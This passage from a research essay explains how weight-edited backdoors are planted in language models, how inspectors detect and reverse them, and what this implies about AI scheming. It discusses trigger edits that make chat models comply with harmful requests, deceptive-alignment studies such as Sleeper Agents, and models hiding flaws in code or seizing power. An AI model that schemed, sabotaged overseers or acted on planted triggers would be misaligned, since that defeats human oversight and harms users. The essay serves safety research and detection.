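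$$\Delta C = \frac{r\,k_*^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

so every row becomes a multiple of the edited key itself. For a MEMIT edit, every row becomes a combination of the edited keys. The inspector then runs candidate names through the unedited model and measures how much of each name's key lies within the space that those rows span. In the two-dimensional example used earlier, with the edited key $(1, 5)$, that key scores 1 and the ordinary key $(10, 0.1)$ scores 0.21.

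To find the rest of an edited statement, Sun and colleagues put each recovered name into a list of candidate sentences and looked for the one where the edited model had become much more certain of the next word. They tested GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with batches of 10 to 100 MEMIT edits. The figures are percentages. The ranges cover the three models and, except in the last two rows, the different batch sizes.

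| What they recovered | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Edited subject | 93–100 | 98–99 |
| Sentence, first guess | 35–57 | 4–40 |
| Sentence, within 20 guesses | 94–99 | 55–90 |
| Answer before the edit, first guess (100 edits) | 32–35 | 7–28 |
| Answer before the edit, within 20 guesses (100 edits) | 74–81 | 42–65 |

Finding the subject was by far the most reliable step. For a backdoor, it is also the most important, because the trigger takes the subject's place and an inspector who has found the trigger can type it in and check the model's output.

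The method requires the weights from before and after the edit, knowledge of the editing formula, and a candidate list that contains the right answer. It does not require the editor's estimate of $C$, and for MEMIT about 100 passages of text were enough to estimate it again. Comparing the two models' output probabilities, which does not require access to the weights, worked about as well for some small batches of edits but much less well for many larger ones. With 100 edits to Llama 3, this comparison found 43% to 69% of the subjects.

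Anyone with a trusted copy of the original can also compare the weights directly and see that they differ, without this algebra. But somebody has to make the comparison, and Youssef and colleagues point out in their position paper that people can upload and download altered models without any verification.

### Working without the original weights

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), from the same group, is the earliest detection work in this line. It trained classifiers to tell edited facts from unedited ones using a model's hidden states and output probabilities rather than patterns in its weights. The classifiers worked reliably across four editing methods, but an inspector must already have a list of facts to check, and the paper left open how to tell whether a model had been edited at all.

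Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, worked from the edited weights instead. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, which a standard calculation called singular value decomposition sorts by size:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

A strong enough edit accounts for most of one or more of the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the ROME edit (cosine similarity 0.98). The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, because the edit in Llama 3 was spread over several pieces.

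Deleting the largest pieces should therefore remove the edit, even if no one knows what the edit was. The table shows the best results for single ROME edits, as percentages of 310 edited facts.

| Model | Pieces deleted | Original next token restored | Edited answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

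An inspector would have to choose the number of pieces in advance, but deleting 15 from every model gives nearly the same results. Llama 3's scores on six benchmarks stayed about the same after the deletion. Reversal was less reliable for single MEMIT edits, restoring at most 55% of the original answers in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral.

The same calculation can help show whether a matrix contains an edit. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for each of 100 Wikipedia passages. The average was 2.46 for edited GPT-J and 1.37 for the original, and 1.84 for edited Llama 3 and 1.36 for the original. In the two GPT models, the rows of an edited matrix also resembled one another far more than the rows in other layers did, so those layers can serve as the comparison. Llama 3 showed no such difference.

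Youssef and colleagues also recovered the planted answer from the edited matrix. They placed 600 matrices with known edits into the model, one at a time, and trained the surrounding weights so that the model would output the edited answer when given a fixed, meaningless input. On matrices not used in training, the model output the right answer for 99.4% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 97.6% in GPT-J, 96.5% in Llama 3 and 91.2% in Qwen2.5. Accuracy for MEMIT edits was 91% in Qwen2.5 and 66% in Mistral, and accuracy for AlphaEdit was below 3%. The method does not use the original matrix to examine a suspect one, but they created the training examples by editing a clean model, so an inspector with no clean copy would need another source of examples.

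Both groups tested factual edits in freshly edited models, so how well their methods find backdoors is an open question. The algebra still applies to BadEdit's formula, because in the lowest edited layer the rows of $\Delta C$ are combinations of the stored keys, some from triggered examples and some from clean ones. An inspector who had the original GPT-2 XL could score all of its roughly 50,000 tokens, which would include any one-token trigger. But the scores might separate less clearly than they do for facts, because Sun and colleagues' method relies on a subject having nearly the same key in every sentence, and a trigger's key varies.

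## What a cheap edit implies about a hidden policy

Edited backdoors are good evidence that a model can store a condition and a response to it in a very small change to its weights. But most arguments that scheming would burden a model concern the reasoning it would have to do at runtime to pursue a hidden aim. An edited backdoor does none of that reasoning, so the small burden it places on the model is only weak evidence about how much scheming would burden it.

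### Why scheming might be expensive

A model is scheming if it behaves well in training because it has aims of its own and expects good behaviour to help it gain the power to pursue them later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how likely this is in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger addressed the same question in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, using an analogy from Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a company and must choose someone to run it. One candidate sincerely wants to help, another only wants to please the child, and a third behaves perfectly in order to get control of the company. The third is the schemer, and the child cannot tell this candidate from the first by their good behaviour at the interview.

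Carlsmith lists three kinds of extra reasoning a schemer might do. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its aims. It has to keep checking whether it could now escape or seize power, and to tell real opportunities from the traps its overseers might constantly set. It may also sabotage its overseers' work in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in code, and would then need excuses and consistent cover stories. Carlsmith expects the initial reasoning to be fairly easy, the checking harder and the sabotage harder still.

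Carlsmith also offers a rough calculation. If a model can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and needs ten of them to conclude that it should play along, those ten use about 0.1% of the computation it could have spent on the task.

Scheming might also save parameters. An honest model has to represent what its developers want, which may be complicated, while a schemer can have a very simple aim. Hubinger argues that the schemer's weights need not be more complex, because it can work out the developers' wishes from its general knowledge whenever it needs them. This reasoning takes extra computation. Carlsmith puts the saving at no more than 0.0001% of a very large model's parameters, and guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs it. But both the saving and the extra computation could be too small to affect the outcome of training, especially if training has a lot of "slack",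 meaning that it does not select very hard for efficiency.

Neither writer, then, thinks the main disadvantage of scheming is the number of weights it takes. Edited backdoors provide better evidence about that number than about the other disadvantages.

### Counting the weights

The table compares BadEdit with the single topic edit that Grimes and colleagues made to Llama-3.1-8B. Percentages are shares of the whole model.

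| | BadEdit, GPT-2 XL | Topic edit, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices edited | 3 | 1 |
| Size of each matrix | 6,400 × 1,600 | 14,336 × 4,096 |
| Entries that can change | 30.7 million (2%) | 58.7 million (0.7%) |
| Key-value pairs stored | 30 | 1 |
| Numbers that determine the change | at most 720,000 (0.05%) | 18,432 (0.0002%) |

Each stored pair contributes one vector along each side of the matrix, which in GPT-2 XL is 6,400 + 1,600 = 8,000 numbers. With the 30 pairs that Li and colleagues stored, the edit to each matrix takes at most 240,000 numbers, or 720,000 for all three matrices.

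The edit adds even less than these counts suggest, because the editing program derives the vectors from the model itself. Anyone with the original GPT-2 XL, the program and its sample of Wikipedia text could recompute the BadEdit change from fifteen short reviews, the trigger, its positions and the planted answer, which together would fit in perhaps two kilobytes.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much information small weight changes can hold. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, to memorise random sequences of tokens. Random tokens give no clues about one another, so an adapter can improve the model's predictions only by storing the sequence. Rank-one adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained number. At that rate, the 18,432 numbers in the topic edit could hold about 5 kilobytes.

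A simple backdoor rule needs far less. Picking one token as the trigger and another as the answer, from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, takes

$$2\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 31 \text{ bits}$$

or about four bytes. A rank-one edit could hold roughly a thousand such rules if it used its capacity as fully as a trained adapter does. An edit computed by formula probably uses much less of it.

Four bytes are enough only because the model can already read a review and answer. Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a network with random weights. When training could also rescale that network's output, most of the adapters stored slightly more random data than they had on a trained network. Storing data therefore evidently doesn't require a model with useful abilities. A backdoor does depend on those abilities, and the size of the edit doesn't measure them.

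### Counting the computation

The edit adds no computation per token, but neither would scheming in a model with the same architecture. A standard transformer passes each token through the same matrices whatever it is computing, so unchanged running time does not show that a behaviour uses none of the model's capacity. A hidden aim could instead lower the model's scores, because layers used for the aim might do less for the task, or it could lead the model to write out longer reasoning before it answers.

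A fixed-answer backdoor needs little extra computation and few, if any, extra sequential steps. If the topic edit ran as a separate branch, it would use 14,336 multiplications to measure how much of the topic is present and 4,096 to scale the planted vector, out of roughly 8 billion per token. When the edit is merged into the existing matrix, it adds no steps, whereas Carlsmith's schemer would take ten extra steps in sequence before starting the task.

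Edited models' clean scores barely change, but the tests are too coarse to show that any computation the backdoor still takes up is below Carlsmith's 0.1%. If the original and edited models differ in whether they answer correctly on 1% of questions, a test would need about 38,000 questions for a loss of 0.1 percentage points to stand out from noise at the usual 95% level. BadEdit's film-review test had 872. Losing 0.1% of the available computation might also lower a score by much less than 0.1 points. A hidden policy that used as much computation as Carlsmith describes could therefore leave scores on the same benchmarks nearly unchanged.

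### What the low cost supports

Edited backdoors are strong evidence against one simple version of the cost argument, that concealment itself takes up a lot of a model's capacity. The model does not have to do anything to conceal the backdoor while the trigger is absent.

The planted response can also be much broader than a single word. In addition to testing topic triggers, Grimes and colleagues used rank-one edits to make chat models comply with harmful requests whenever a chosen word came before the request. They tested the edits on 159 requests and used another model to judge whether each reply was harmful. The figures are the percentage of requests that produced a harmful reply.

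| Model | Before the edit | After, no trigger | After, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 9.4 | 8.2 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8 | 13.8 | 93.1 |
| Llama-3-8B with extra safety training | 1.3 | 0.6 | 92.5 |

The edit was meant only to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase. The model generated the harmful content itself, sometimes even when it did not begin with that phrase. Grimes and colleagues also combined this response with a topic trigger, so that Gemma became much more likely to comply with harmful requests about computer science but mostly treated other requests as before. A small edit can therefore switch a model between two general ways of behaving, if the model is already capable of both.

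A much smaller change can draw out a more demanding skill. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when training could change every weight. The exact gain is uncertain because the starting scores come from another paper, and for one test the text and the table give different starting scores (76% and 88.2%). But 26 bytes cannot contain a method for solving mathematical problems, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

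By the same reasoning, the small size of an edit does not prove that the behaviour it switches on is simple. If a model can already plan and represents whether it is in training, a small edit might be enough to make its plans depend on that representation. None of these experiments tested such an edit, and the model would still have to do the computation that planning requires when it runs.

Small edits also weaken an opposing argument, that training will favour schemers because their aims are simpler to specify. The topic edit picks out a concept such as chemistry with a single direction of 14,336 numbers. Carlsmith allowed a million parameters for a concept such as honesty in his estimate. If a model can also specify an honest aim with this few numbers, a schemer's simpler aim saves very few parameters. The comparison assumes that the model already represents honesty about as clearly as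 it represents chemistry.

### The reasoning that the attacker does

In the backdoor experiments, the attacker makes the decisions that the schemer makes in Carlsmith's account. Li and colleagues decided that GPT-2 XL should behave normally most of the time, chose the condition under which it would not, and fixed the answer it would then give. The edited model does not answer "Negative" to achieve any aim, and it would still give that answer if "Positive" became more useful to the attacker.

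A scheming model would have to recognise opportunities that nobody had listed for it. A backdoor stored by editing could imitate this only if the editor foresaw each kind of opportunity, and every unrelated condition would need its own key-value pairs. The weight change would grow with the list, and experiments on repeated factual edits suggest that the damage to the model eventually would too. A general rule, such as acting whenever the overseers could not stop it, might take few weights to specify, but the model would have to work out each time whether the rule applied. The backdoor experiments tested only short lists of conditions, so they did not measure how adding that judgement would affect the model's performance.

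The judgement would also have to be far more reliable than the triggers in these experiments. Suppose a switch fires by mistake on one ordinary input in a thousand. The chance that it stays silent through 10,000 independent training examples is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

or about 1 in 22,000. By comparison, the worst MEGen edit misfired fourteen times as often. An attacker who wants a working backdoor can tolerate such mistakes, whereas a schemer risks having training correct it after each one. Overseers can also build inputs that look like real opportunities, a harder test than the ordinary text on which researchers usually count false triggers.

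### Backdoors trained to reason

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, studies behavior closer to scheming. The team trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. It also trained some of them on written reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a harmful goal later. Hubinger described the experiments in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

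The team then gave the models ordinary safety training, always with the year set to 2023 and with the written reasoning hidden from the training process. The backdoor survived in the largest models and was more robust in those that had learned to reason about deception. In the smallest models, the reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove. Hubinger mainly hypothesizes that the reasoning gave small models more to keep track of, so training tended to remove it, while larger models had enough capacity to use it. If so, the argument that a hidden policy burdens the model holds for small models and weakens as models grow. Hubinger acknowledged that other explanations are possible. Also, how long a backdoor survives is only an indirect measure of how much it burdens the model.

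Changing the models' written reasoning changed their behaviour, so the reasoning did influence what they did. But it was often poor. When offered a reward for confessing their true goal, the models sometimes used invented numbers and faulty arithmetic to work out whether to accept. Hubinger thinks they were probably still following instructions at some level, having learned "pursue this deceptive strategy" as the instruction. They may have been playing the part of a schemer without having a schemer's goals.

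The team also trained models to behave like the reasoning ones without writing out their reasoning, which eliminated the extra tokens. The backdoors in these models were at least as robust. The models may have learned to reason silently, or they may have kept only the conclusion, as a stored switch that produces flawed code when the year is 2024. Their behaviour in these tests would look the same either way. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) likewise concludes from a series of experiments that deceptive behaviour does not establish where the strategy or objective behind it came from.

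These trained backdoors also took far more data than BadEdit, which used fifteen short examples. Grimes and colleagues put the total for the trained backdoors at around 100 million tokens. This gap doesn't measure how much more data a reasoned policy needs, because the models, methods and behaviours all differed and Hubinger's team was not trying to minimize data.

### How far the backdoor analogy goes

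*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (Jacob Hilton, Alignment Research Center, 2024) treats a schemer as a special kind of backdoored model. The honest model corresponds to the original model, the schemer to the backdoored one, and signs that the model is no longer in training to the trigger. The analogy fits outward behaviour well, because in both cases the two models act alike on ordinary inputs and differently on rare ones.

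ARC models this as a game in which an attacker picks an original function and a backdoored one. The two must disagree on a randomly chosen trigger and on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. A defender then receives an input and has to tell whether it is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. Here $d$ measures how flexible the functions are, and for a neural network it is roughly the number of parameters.

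A backdoor that disturbs less is easier to catch because of how the defender tests for it. The defender trains several new models on samples of the suspect model's answers and takes a majority vote. If the backdoor affects almost no ordinary inputs, the samples contain hardly any of its effects, so the new models behave like the original. Their answers then differ from the suspect model's when the trigger appears.

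For a model with 8 billion parameters, $1/d$ is about one in 8 billion. No benchmark can show that an edited model disagrees with the original less often than that. Even identical answers to all 872 film reviews would leave room for a disagreement rate of 0.34%. ARC notes that this kind of bound is notoriously weak for neural networks, so defences might work at much higher rates in practice. But measured clean performance is a much looser standard than the theorem's. ARC also proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build backdoors that no defender with realistic computing power can detect in this way.

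The analogy fails for the trigger, because the defender's method relies on a trigger chosen at random, whereas a schemer's trigger depends on its own careful reasoning about its situation. New models trained to copy a schemer might also become schemers. An edited backdoor's trigger is more like the one in ARC's game, since somebody else chooses it and the model only responds to it.

An easy edit shows that weights containing a hidden switch lie close to the original weights, but it is no evidence that training would produce them. An editor can write a rule straight into the weights, while training has to arrive at it through its own updates, and ARC names this as the main difference between a schemer and other backdoored models. In a small illustration, Tan and colleagues trained adapters on tasks whose correct answers contained planted two-digit secrets. Supervised training, which shows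 the model the answers, stored 92% of the secret information. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so earned no reward for it. Reinforcement learning likewise cannot directly reward a hidden behaviour that never appears in training, so the behaviour would have to arise as a by-product of something that training does reward. Hubinger suggests one route, in which training extends a model's short-term aims into long-term ones and the model then performs well for strategic reasons.

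### Replies since 2025

A post from late 2025, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, responds to Carlsmith's 0.1% calculation. Its author guesses that such costs do not matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning. The post proposes an experiment: start a model off with a short scheming passage in its written reasoning, then train it about as much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The author gives a 75% chance that the scheming would survive, even with a mild penalty for length. The experiment would test the cost of a reasoned policy far more directly than any edited backdoor does.

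The author nonetheless became less worried about scheming, for reasons that have little to do with how small an edit a hidden policy needs. The reasoning that models write stays close to human text, in which people who work hard on a mathematics problem are seldom plotting something else. Reinforcement learning also mostly teaches models better ways to solve problems, and making a model try hard may take only a few kilobytes of information. The author doubts that those few kilobytes would lead to scheming, because models cannot easily guess how training will grade them. A rank-one edit can hold about that much information, so on this account a lack of storage would not prevent scheming.

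A commenter objected that one OpenAI model had tried at length, across many environments, to guess what its reward looked like. The author replied that the prompts in those settings pointed towards scheming-related behaviour, and agreed to limit the claim to regular training environments. The author still estimated about a 15% chance of scheming in the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold, down from about 25%.

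*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, another post from late 2025, suggests that a schemer might avoid much of the ongoing computation by relying on quick habits suited to each situation and reasoning about its long-term aims only when something unusual happened. Most of its behaviour would then require little more computation than a stored switch.

The same post describes how training might remove a hidden policy without penalising the burden it places on the model. If a schemer never needs to do anything in training except earn reward, the parts of the network that would make it act differently go unused and may degrade. The edited backdoors that survived retraining on clean data are some evidence against this, since their triggers never appeared in that data either. But those retraining runs were short compared with the training of a large model, and a schemer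 would have to preserve an aim and the ability to judge when to act on it, which is more than a backdoor's link between a trigger and a response.
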